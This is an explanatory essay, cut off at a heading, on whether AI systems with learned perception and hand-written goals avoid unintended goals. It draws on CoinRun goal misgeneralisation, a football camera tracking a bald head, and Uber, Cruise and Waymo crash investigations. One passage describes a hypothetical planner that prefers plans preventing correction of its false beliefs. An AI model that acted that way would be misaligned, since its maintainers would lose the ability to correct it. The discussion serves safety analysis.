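# Can an AI system's goals stay hand-specified if only its perception is learned?

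## What it means to learn only perception

An AI system that acts in the world has to work out what is around it and then choose what to do. A self-driving car turns camera images into a list of nearby vehicles and people, then picks a path between them. Engineers can write either part by hand, as rules and formulas, or have a program learn it from data. Learning has the clearest advantage in recognition, where learned programs are more accurate than hand-written ones. Engineers continued to write the decision part by hand for longer, and many working machines still combine learned recognition with hand-written decision rules.

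People who worry about AI safety are interested in combining learned perception with hand-specified goals. They fear that training might give a system a goal nobody intended, and they hope this cannot happen if training never changes the part that sets the goals. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed an architecture for general AI that puts a fixed cost function on top of a learned predictor, and in 2026 people were still proposing learned perception with classical planning as a safer way to build human-level machines. The hope is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on how much of the goal is specified in the hand-written part.

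### The parts and how they connect

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual software of an automated car as a chain that runs from sensing through perception, planning and control to the actuators that move the wheels. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data, x. The perception module, the learned part, turns x into a description of the world, f(x), such as a list of objects with their classes and positions, or a map of free and occupied space.

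The decision logic takes over from there. People wrote it, and it contains a hand-specified goal U, a rule or formula that training does not change. U gives each possible action a score, on the assumption that the description is right. The system works out the scores and carries out the action with the highest one:

a* = argmax over a of U(a, f(x))

Suppose a car has only two actions, braking and driving on. Its engineers give braking a score of 0. Driving on scores 1 if the list f(x) shows nobody in the lane and −100 if it shows someone, so the car brakes when the list shows a pedestrian there. A flat rule such as "stop at a red light" can also be written as scores, with every action except stopping scoring very low whenever the list contains a red light. The formula uses x only inside f, so the decision logic has access to the street only through the list.

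### How much of the system learns

In the most modest design, the system learns only recognition. People write all the later steps, including any assumption about how things will move, such as that a cyclist will keep a constant speed.

A more ambitious design also learns a world model, which predicts how the world will change, including in response to the system's own actions. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual exchange, in which the deciding part of the system submits candidate actions, or whole sequences of them, and the world model returns a predicted outcome for each. A planner can then look several steps ahead by trying many action sequences in the model and keeping the one that scores best. Some world models return a predicted latent state, which is a list of numbers, without human labels, that represents the situation. Others return the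 predicted total reward of the sequence, so the scoring itself is learned. A system with a hand-written search procedure can therefore still have learned most of its goal.

End-to-end learning trains one network from sensor data to action, with no hand-written decision logic in between. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1989 vehicle whose small neural network, with 29 units in its middle layer, turned a coarse road image and laser distances into a steering direction. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) defines modern end-to-end planners as systems that optimise the entire path from raw sensor data to a planned trajectory or control commands. People still specify the reward or the examples that steer training, but the finished system has no formula U to look up.

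The most capable AI systems of 2026 belong to this last kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), and in the process learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a first round of training on a large body of data and a second round meant to bring the models' behaviour in line with a written constitution. People wrote that constitution, but it serves as a training target rather than as U, so Anthropic has to test how closely the finished model keeps to it. Automated driving has changed more slowly. Ullrich and colleagues found that the modular chain was still predominant, with learning spreading into its separate links.

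### The case for confining learning to perception

The main argument starts from goal misgeneralisation, a failure that trained policies (rules for choosing actions) are prone to. The policy behaves well in training but pursues a different goal in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents dodged enemies as competently as before but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

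The reward in CoinRun was correct, but going right earned as much as reaching the coin on every training level, and the agent learned to go right. More varied training helps a good deal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the outcome, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere in it. But somebody has to think of varying the coin's position, and in a more complex environment nobody can list every such coincidence in advance.

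A system with a hand-specified goal has no trained policy in which this could happen. If an engineer writes "go to the coin" and the perception module supplies the coin's position, the planner heads for the coin wherever it is. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an agent whose capabilities fail risks only accidents caused by incompetence. If they are right, confining learning to perception replaces the worse danger with the milder one.

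People can also read the goal and change it. If a car follows cyclists too closely, somebody can find the term for following distance, increase it, and know exactly what they have changed. A trained driving network has no such term to edit, so its owners have to retrain it and then check what else has changed.

Learning only perception also makes faults easier to trace. After an accident, investigators can check the perception module's output and how the decision logic used it, and so find out which of them failed. Kapse counts this among the main strengths of modular designs and finds it hard to identify the source of errors in end-to-end ones. According to Ullrich and colleagues, fixed interfaces between modules also let engineers verify one module on its own and replace it without proving the whole car safe again, provided each module performs according to its specification.

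### What the system in fact optimises

A misperception is a difference between what the learned part outputs and what is there, and the decision logic carries it through into the system's actions. Kapse gives the standard example: a perception module misclassifies a traffic light, the planner chooses a path as if the light were green, and the car may drive into a collision while obeying every hand-written rule.

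Besides causing occasional accidents, systematic perception errors can affect a system's actions just as a change of goal would. Let d be a full and true description of the scene, including whatever affects the perception module's output, such as the light. If the module errs systematically, its report is a fixed distortion of the truth, f(x) = g(d), and the system maximises U(a, g(d)). Define a new goal, U′(a, d) = U(a, g(d)). A second system with perfect perception and the goal U′ would choose the same action as the first in every situation.

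Suppose a car has the hand-specified goal of never hitting a pedestrian, but its learned perception module misses people in dark clothing at night. It drives like a car that sees perfectly but whose goal makes an exception for those people. No engineer wrote that exception, and none would approve it. The system's effective objective is the hand-specified goal applied to the perception module's output rather than to the world itself, and this objective determines how the car drives.

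The equivalence holds only when the perception error is regular. A module that misses one pedestrian in a thousand at random makes the car less reliable without giving it anything that resembles another goal. The equivalence also concerns only behaviour, and the two cars would need quite different repairs. Still, it complicates the claim that training leaves the goals alone, because whenever engineers retrain the perception module, they change g, and with it the effective objective, even if they do not edit U.

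Perception also limits which goals anyone can specify. If two scenes produce the same description, every possible U leads to the same action in both. Ullrich and colleagues compare a city street, where a school has just let out and children may step from between parked cars, with a motorway that has a queue in one lane. A map of free space looks much the same for both. The car may use the space at normal speed on the motorway but should slow down on the street, and a rule based only on the map cannot distinguish the two cases. The perception module has made no mistake here, but its description leaves out information the goal depends on.

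The mechanism behind goal misgeneralisation can also occur inside f. The CoinRun agents confused two things that had always gone together in training. A recogniser can likewise learn "small, pale and round" where its makers meant "ball", if the training images never show one without the other. Recognisers are usually trained by supervised learning, on labelled examples, and Langosco and colleagues note that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to distinguish in that setting. Confining learning to perception therefore removes the trained policy but keeps the trained concepts, and the hand-written goal refers to the world through those concepts.

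### The camera at Inverness

A football match in Scotland gave a clear and harmless example. In October 2020, Inverness Caledonian Thistle played Ayr United while Covid rules kept supporters out of the ground, and more than 1,600 people watched a live stream instead. The club had replaced its camera operators with an automatic system from Pixellot. NDTV's *AI Camera Ruins Football Game By Mistaking Referee's Bald Head For Ball* quotes the club's earlier announcement of cameras with "in-built, AI, ball-tracking technology". The sun was out, and the camera kept leaving the ball to follow the bald head of a linesman, John McCrossan.

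Viewers missed the build-up to Ayr's goal, as the Inverness Courier reported in *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*, and the commentator apologised to them. Accounts differ on how often the camera followed the linesman's head instead of the ball. The league said there were a few brief instances, one supporter complained of seeing the ball for only half the match, and STV News, in *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match* (2020), said it happened "intermittently".

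None of these reports describes the software, so the following division of it is a reconstruction, though a natural one. The input x is the video, and the perception module outputs a position for the ball, f(x). The hand-specified goal is to keep that position in the middle of the picture, so U(a, f(x)) could be minus the distance between the centre of the shot and f(x). For most of the match the module output the ball's position. When sunlight bounced off McCrossan's head, it output the head's position instead, and the pointing rule worked correctly in both cases.

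Another camera, with flawless perception but a different goal, would have produced the same footage, frame by frame, if that goal were to follow the ball unless a sunlit bald head was in view, and then to follow the head. The footage therefore can't rule out this second explanation. People rightly dismiss it because they know that Pixellot sells cameras for following balls and that no customer ever asked for one that follows bald heads.

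Nobody suggested fixing the problem by rewriting the goal. Supporters wanted to change the scene itself, by having bald linesmen wear hats or wigs, or to change the camera's input, by moving it to the other side of the ground, away from the glare. Pixellot told STV News that it was already working on an improvement for the next game.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

The two accounts of the camera illustrate a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer who knows how a person would act in every situation could work out what the person wants. They split the person into a reward function R, which scores actions in situations, and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes more than a search over plans. It covers all the person's rationality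 and irrationality, including false beliefs. An explanation of the person is any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π, where π is the person's complete policy.

Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some p produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because p can be the component that produces the policy π whatever the reward is. Watching behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows the whole policy. In the camera example, one pair that fits the behaviour combines the goal of following the ball with an occasional false belief about where it is. Another combines perfect rationality with a goal that gives 1 point to whatever the camera does and 0 to everything else. A third has no goal and a component that points the camera by reflex. A fourth flips the signs of both the goal and p, so the camera wants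 to avoid the ball but reliably chooses actions that work against that goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, does not single out the sensible pair when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The absurd pairs have short programs, since each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, and no explanation of a policy can be much shorter than the policy itself. The program for the pair with both signs flipped is about as long as the program for the sensible one. They argue more informally that a realistic account of a person's biases takes a longer program than the absurd pairs do. To choose correctly, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and cannot get these from any amount of observation.

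A defender of confinement can reasonably reply that Armstrong and Mindermann had human beings in mind, whose source code nobody can read. Engineers who specify a goal by hand know U because they wrote it, so only the other half of the pair is unknown. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives this reply some support by setting out a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt for the case in which the agent's utility is known. Suppose experimenters change the agent's environment in many separate ways, tell it about each change, and find that its choices always come within a small margin δ of the best possible. Those choices then determine an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that matters to its goal, and the error shrinks to zero as δ does. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extracts a similar model from agents that can pursue many different goals, although its bound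 is trivial for agents whose goals reach only one step ahead, such as a camera that only centres the next frame.

The theorem assumes that the agent performs well under every change, which a faulty perception module gives good reason to doubt. It also requires observing the agent under those changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows why, using an imaginary medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Two world models agree exactly on the results in ordinary patients, with an average outcome of 0.4 for the first treatment and 0.6 for the second. They disagree about a patient whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. In one model the second treatment is better for this patient, 0.8 against 0.2, and in the other the first is better, 0.8 against 0.4. An observer who knew the system's goal and had watched it treat any number of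 ordinary patients could not tell which treatment it would choose here, so learning what a system takes to be true requires intervening as well as watching.

### Three questions for each case

That kind of interference is easy in a modular system because there is an interface between perception and decision logic. Engineers can disconnect the perception module, type in a correct description by hand, and see what the decision logic does with it.

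One way to tell a perception error from a goal error is to ask whether correct information would change the behaviour. At Inverness it would have, because the pointing rule turns the camera to the ball when given the ball's true position. Such an error is a false belief, and on a widely used definition it does not count against the system's goals. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, whatever its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples for somebody, not knowing that they prefer oranges, is still aligned. (He adds that such talk may stop making sense for very limited systems, and a football camera is surely near that limit.) If a correct description leaves the behaviour unchanged, the fault lies in U. This is goal misalignment, in which the system competently pursues something its designers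 did not intend. The test is hard to apply to an end-to-end network, which has no place to insert a corrected list, and this makes even the textbook case less clear. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent like theirs "might not recognize the coin" in a new place, which sounds like a perception error, but they classify the failure as one of goals.

Decision logic that searches over many options can favour the learned model's errors. The camera's pointing rule received one position and aimed at it, so its mistake was an accident caused by glare and a bald head. A planner with a world model compares many plans and keeps the one with the best predicted result. Suppose it compares ten thousand plans, and the model badly overrates one in a thousand. About ten plans then have inflated scores, and the winner will very probably be one of them. The error rate is 0.1% across all plans but near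 100% among the plans the system carries out. The fault is still a false belief, because correct information would change the behaviour, but the search makes the error much more likely to affect the chosen plan than it would be by chance.

*Does the system act to keep the error in place?* An error can prolong itself without any such tendency. A camera that physically turned towards a linesman might lose sight of the ball and so have nothing to correct it, but it would not have turned for that reason. The test is whether an action scores higher because it preserves the false report. For that to happen, the system must be able to affect its own sensors or the people who maintain them, and to predict how doing so would change its later descriptions. Such a system could predict that a corrected report would lower its score, and U, working as usual, would then give a higher score to a plan that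 prevents the correction. The Inverness camera could not make such a prediction, and it had no means of preventing a correction, such as McCrossan putting on a hat.

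## Three driving failures: Uber in Tempe, Cruise in San Francisco, Waymo and the utility pole

Investigators have published enough about a few automated-car crashes for outsiders to work out which part of the system failed. In both the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, the software had a pedestrian's location or direction of travel wrong, and hand-written rules made the consequences worse. In Phoenix, a robotaxi drove into a utility pole that it had detected. Whether that was a mistake of perception or of goals depends on what one number in its software represented.

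### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software, with an operator at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the software's record of the last seconds before the crash. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* and shows how the software classified the woman at each point and what path it predicted for her.

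| Seconds before impact | Class label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, like all later labels) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | several switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
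| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The software detected her early and kept tracking her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

The classifier was very probably trained on data, as such classifiers generally were by 2018, although the NTSB described only its output, not how it was built. The steps that turned a label into a predicted path look like ordinary hand-written rules, and they did more damage than the labels alone could have.

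### How the rules used the labels

Uber's software gave most classified objects a "goal", meaning a prediction of where the object was heading, not a goal of the car itself. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane got the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic. The software then combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its past locations) to work out several possible paths.

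Whenever the label changed, however, the software stopped using the woman's tracking history, so it could not tell that she was moving. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could predict a path for them from their measured speed as long as the label "pedestrian" did not change.

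Together these rules produced two wrong predictions, neither of which made the car slow down. Just after a relabelling, the system treated the woman as a stationary object in another lane. If the new label was "vehicle" or "bicycle" and lasted a moment, the system predicted that she would travel along that lane.

Her recorded positions were a better guide to her path than the label. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second covers nearly five metres in three and a half seconds, more than the width of a typical lane. A rule that simply extended her line of movement would have predicted that she would cross in front of the car, however the software classified her.

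The software also predicted the wrong path when it had not lost the history. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave the software a full second to detect the sideways movement. It still predicted that the bicycle would travel up the next lane. The NTSB cautions that path prediction used many more factors than its timeline shows, but the most likely explanation is that the assumption about bicycles outweighed such a short history.

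These rules are factual assumptions, not goals the car was trying to achieve. Engineers hand-coded the assumptions that bicycles follow their lane, unidentified objects stay put, and people cross at crosswalks. The car acted as if they were true, but in Tempe they were false. Even if only perception is learned, the hand-written part of a system can therefore still contain false beliefs.

The test of supplying a correct description gives a mixed result here. If the software had steadily labeled her a pedestrian from the first detection, it could have used her measured speed and might well have predicted the crossing. If the correct label had arrived only at 2.6 seconds, the software would have erased her history, as it did with any change of label, and assigned her no goal because of her distance from a crosswalk. A correct label therefore did not guarantee a correct prediction. The car would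 have braked reliably only if it had been given her correct path, and people had written the rules for predicting that path.

### When the car had to brake

The car was travelling at 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second. Uber had limited its automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 m/s³. These limits determined how late the car could start braking and still stop in time.

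Deceleration took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to its maximum. The car would lose ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s in that time, and would travel

20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 ≈ 25.9 metres.

It would then be moving at 15.2 m/s, and at full braking would need another

15.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.5 metres.

The total is about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds at its original speed, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact.

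At that moment the software's description of the scene contained a bicycle travelling up the next lane and nothing in the car's way. The decision logic drove correctly for that scene. It planned to slow only for a right turn at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it relabelled the object as a bicycle fully in the lane, and the car could no longer steer round it. The car was then doing 43 mph, about 22 metres from the woman, and needed about 39 metres to stop within its braking limits.

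By this point the software had detected that a collision was imminent. It still mislabelled the pedestrian as a bicycle, but correcting the label would not have made it brake. A different set of hand-written rules now applied. The software suppressed any planned braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, the software could brake hard if the braking it was allowed was enough to prevent the collision. Otherwise it was to sound a warning and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

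The car hit the woman at 39 mph. How much it could have slowed in the last 1.2 seconds depended mostly on braking limits that engineers had chosen. If it had braked as hard as those limits allowed, with brakes that responded at once, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the jerk limit made the braking build up slowly. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ and the same maximum deceleration, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

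The car would have behaved the same way with a perfect description, so this part of the failure was not a false belief. It isn't a clear case of goal misalignment either, because Uber's engineers intended this behavior, expecting the operator to brake in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while her phone distracted her. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. They also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, and found that the rule against emergency braking in unavoidable crashes had made testing more dangerous.

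The one-second delay also shows how the learned part of a system can shape the hand-written part. Engineers added the delay because they did not trust the perception module's alarms, but it also applied to a correct alarm about a real pedestrian. Readers need to know how often the perception module was wrong to understand what the engineers intended, because the decision logic alone could suggest that they valued a smooth ride above a person's life.

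Uber removed the delay before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The new software braked in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the impact, and Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used both the positions and the label to predict the object's path. Uber stopped disabling Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving. It reported no increase in false alarms in tests at up to 25 mph.

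The new jerk limit would have moved the last moment for braking from 2.1 to about 1.6 seconds before impact. At that point the old software still placed a bicycle in the next lane, so this change alone could have softened the crash, but preventing it required a better prediction. Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018 and reported that the new version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version had better labels as well as better rules, so the replay cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

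### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a different kind of failure. On 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the lane beside a Cruise robotaxi. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The empty robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

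Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) later published the analysis in a filing to a California regulator. Many passages are blacked out, but the main chain of events is clear.

The robotaxi had software that detected collisions and chose how the car responded. After detecting contact, it used the latest tracked positions of nearby objects to estimate how serious the collision was and whether it had happened at the front, rear, left or right. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the response depended on these estimates and on who or what was involved. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was.

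The robotaxi's front bumper hit the woman, but she was so low and so close to the car that its lidars could hardly detect her. Only one raised leg was in view, bent outwards towards the next lane. The software therefore got her position wrong and concluded that she had been at the side of the car. The robotaxi followed its rule for side impacts, which was to pull over in what Cruise called an outermost lane stop. The rule for frontal impacts was to make an emergency stop.

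Unlike in Tempe, the class label made no difference to this decision. The robotaxi's classification of the woman had also become intermittent after the Nissan hit her, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after the collision. Cruise's engineers had written the collision rules to treat anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, including objects the software could not identify. The rule did not protect the woman against a mistake about where she was.

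The failure also depended on a second false description, a mislabelled lane edge in the car's map. When the robotaxi first stopped, it was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule was meant to take it. Because of the map error, the software rejected the spot and looked for another one further on. With a correct map, the car could apparently have satisfied even the wrong rule by staying still.

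This was a false belief by the test of correct information, because the decision logic would have ordered an emergency stop if it had received "front" instead of "side". It is harder to establish how much of the belief came from learning. Exponent described the robotaxi's prediction of other people's movements as a deep-learning model, but the published analysis does not include how Cruise built the tracking or the estimate of the impact's location. Those parts functioned as a perception module, whether or not all of them were trained.

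### The rule that let the car move again

The rule for pulling over was also partly to blame. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the published investigations into a single timeline. He points out that the robotaxi stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before it set off again. Cruise's remote staff, who could look through the car's cameras, connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already dragging the woman.

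Koopman argues that no automated vehicle should move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car. The robotaxi had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away when another vehicle hit her. It then lost track of her, whereas a human driver would have wondered where she had gone. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. The car finally stopped because it detected an inconsistency in the rotation of its wheels and treated it as a fault. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

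A calculation shows why the rule allowed the car to move too readily. Let p be the probability that somebody is under the car, L the harm done by moving if somebody is, and c the harm done by blocking the lane until a person has checked. The expected harm is pL from moving and c from staying, so the car should stay whenever p is greater than c/L. If dragging somebody is ten thousand times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when the chance of a trapped person is below one in ten thousand. Just after a car has hit an unidentified object that might be a person, with its sensors partly blocked, its data can rarely justify an estimate that low.

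In the recall notice, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That rate helps show how dangerous the fleet was, but it is the wrong number for judging the rule, which operates only after a collision, when somebody is far more likely to be under the car than during an average mile. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make its cars move away quickly. That would have been an understandable reason to give weight to c, but it doesn't justify ignoring a small p.

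Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It updated the collision detection subsystem and reported that a car with the update would have stayed still in the same circumstances. Cruise did not specify in the notice whether the update improved the estimate of where an impact had happened or made the car respond more cautiously when that estimate was doubtful. Either change would have helped the woman under the car, but the more cautious response would also help when the system misjudges a person's location for some other reason.

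Earlier in the same crossing, the robotaxi correctly predicted that the woman would be out of its lane before it arrived, but its driving was still questionable. While she crossed in front of it, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph over 2.6 seconds. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce their speed. Correcting the perception module would not have prevented the acceleration, because the module had made no mistake. The car needed a rule that made it slow down even when it expected the road to be clear. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated whether Cruise cars were showing enough caution around pedestrians in the roadway.

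The software also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them. Its planning checked each path for a conflict with the robotaxi's own, but had no step that used the predictions to consider what would happen if the Nissan hit her. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, just as she landed in its lane, would still have avoided contact. The car sent its brake command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but Koopman considers that comparison too generous to a machine whose makers promote its fast reactions.

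### The utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, while pulling over to pick up a passenger. The Robot Report, a trade news site, gave the speed as 8 mph. Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated the software and maps on all 672 affected vehicles and filed a recall.

At first sight this is the reverse of the San Francisco failure, because the car detected the pole and drove into it anyway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold for such a collision. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had given the pole a low damage score. The pole was in the car's intended path. There was no other object near the pole that the car would have avoided.

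The low damage score is the important condition. A driving system needs to distinguish things it must not hit from things it can safely drive through, because braking hard for every drifting plastic bag would endanger the traffic behind it. A natural solution is to score the damage a collision would do. Suppose the planner's penalty is 3 points for steering round an object, and the object's damage score for hitting it. The car then steers round anything with a score of 1,000 and drives through anything with a score of 1. A planner that receives a score of 1 for a utility pole will drive into the pole, even though its arithmetic is correct.

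The recall report shows that the software detected the pole, since it could not have scored an object it had not found. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a blog post about the recall, states that the software also classified the pole correctly, and speculates that people had set the "OK to hit" value for all utility poles everywhere by hand, or partly by hand. If so, the car perceived the pole correctly and crashed because that value was wrong. The post presents this as the simplest explanation and allows that there are others.

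Waymo's own account does not confirm it. The company attributed the score to the perception system and entered "not reported" in the form's space for the cause of the defect. The wording of the conditions also gives a weak reason to doubt that all poles shared one fixed value. Waymo listed the low score as a condition the particular object had to meet, as if other poles might have had higher scores. That would fit a score calculated for each object, perhaps by a trained network, but it could equally reflect different values for different kinds of pole-like object.

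The difference matters to anyone who wants to keep learning out of a system's goals. If an engineer typed the number into a table, people can find it, read it and correct it, as a hand-specified goal requires. If a trained network produced the number, the system learned how bad it is to hit things. Engineers could still have written the whole formula by hand, including the instruction to minimise damage, but one of its most important quantities would come from training. That quantity would matter just as much to the goal if the network were called a perception module.

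Even if a person set the damage score by hand, it could be either a factual error or a wrong goal. The same low number could mean that hitting the pole would do little damage, which is false, or that damage to the pole does not matter, which is a judgment about what to care about. On the first reading, the score is another false factual assumption written by hand, like Uber's assumption that bicycles follow their lane. The test of supplying correct information gives different results depending on where one supplies it. Giving the decision logic the correct class, "utility pole", would have changed nothing if the software already had it, but a correct damage score would have made the car avoid the pole.

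The distinction mattered less to the people who had to repair the car. The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score* (2024) describes the software change in its title. Waymo also added hard road edges to its maps near poles, so that the car would keep away from them even if a pole's score was wrong. The blog post fairly calls the map change a workaround, but an independent barrier is useful when nobody can be certain that every score is right.

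Waymo's four conditions suggest how such an error could have survived reviews, simulation and road testing. Utility poles usually stand behind a kerb, where the map has a hard edge, and other things that the car avoids are often nearby. On most streets, a car with the wrong score would stay away from poles for these other reasons, and its behaviour would look right. Poles and kerbs probably appeared together often enough during testing to hide the error, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun.

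### Waymo and the school buses

A later Waymo recall shows how a change in a car's predictions can alter its behaviour through an existing rule. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, and wait until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. NHTSA opened an investigation that October, after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

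The cars had features meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features had not caused the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between late September and mid-November.

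Waymo did not say that the new prediction method was learned, but the effect would be the same if it were. The old rule, to get out of the way of priority vehicles, now used different predictions, so the car drove past school buses that were loading. The car's effective objective changed with the software that described the scene. An engineer who checked only the features for priority vehicles would have found nothing new.

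Waymo's main repair changed the decision logic so that the car no longer put getting out of the way above staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm extended. This was sensible, because the new priority protects children even when the car wrongly concludes that it is blocking someone. The repair also shows that the hand-written rules had been incomplete, since they produced reasonable behaviour only as long as the predictions rarely brought the two duties into conflict.

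The repair still depended on the car recognising a loading school bus. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. This time the false description came from a person, and the decision logic acted on it as it would have on a false report from a camera.

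In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA is still investigating what caused the incidents after the repair. If many of them resemble the one in January, the new priorities could not have prevented them, because a car can give a loading school bus absolute priority and still drive past one that is missing from its description of the scene.

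## Formal driving rules and the shift to learned planners

Uber and Cruise rewrote their rules after crashes exposed faults in them. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tried to write rules that it could prove safe in advance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls these rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Since then, several leading developers have started using trained networks to choose the car's path. Any hand-written rules that remain in their cars mostly check the network's output.

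The claim behind RSS is that a car obeying its rules will never cause a crash. The car can still be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. The rules formalise five common-sense principles: a car must not run into the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way, and it must take care where it can't see far and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

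### The safe following distance

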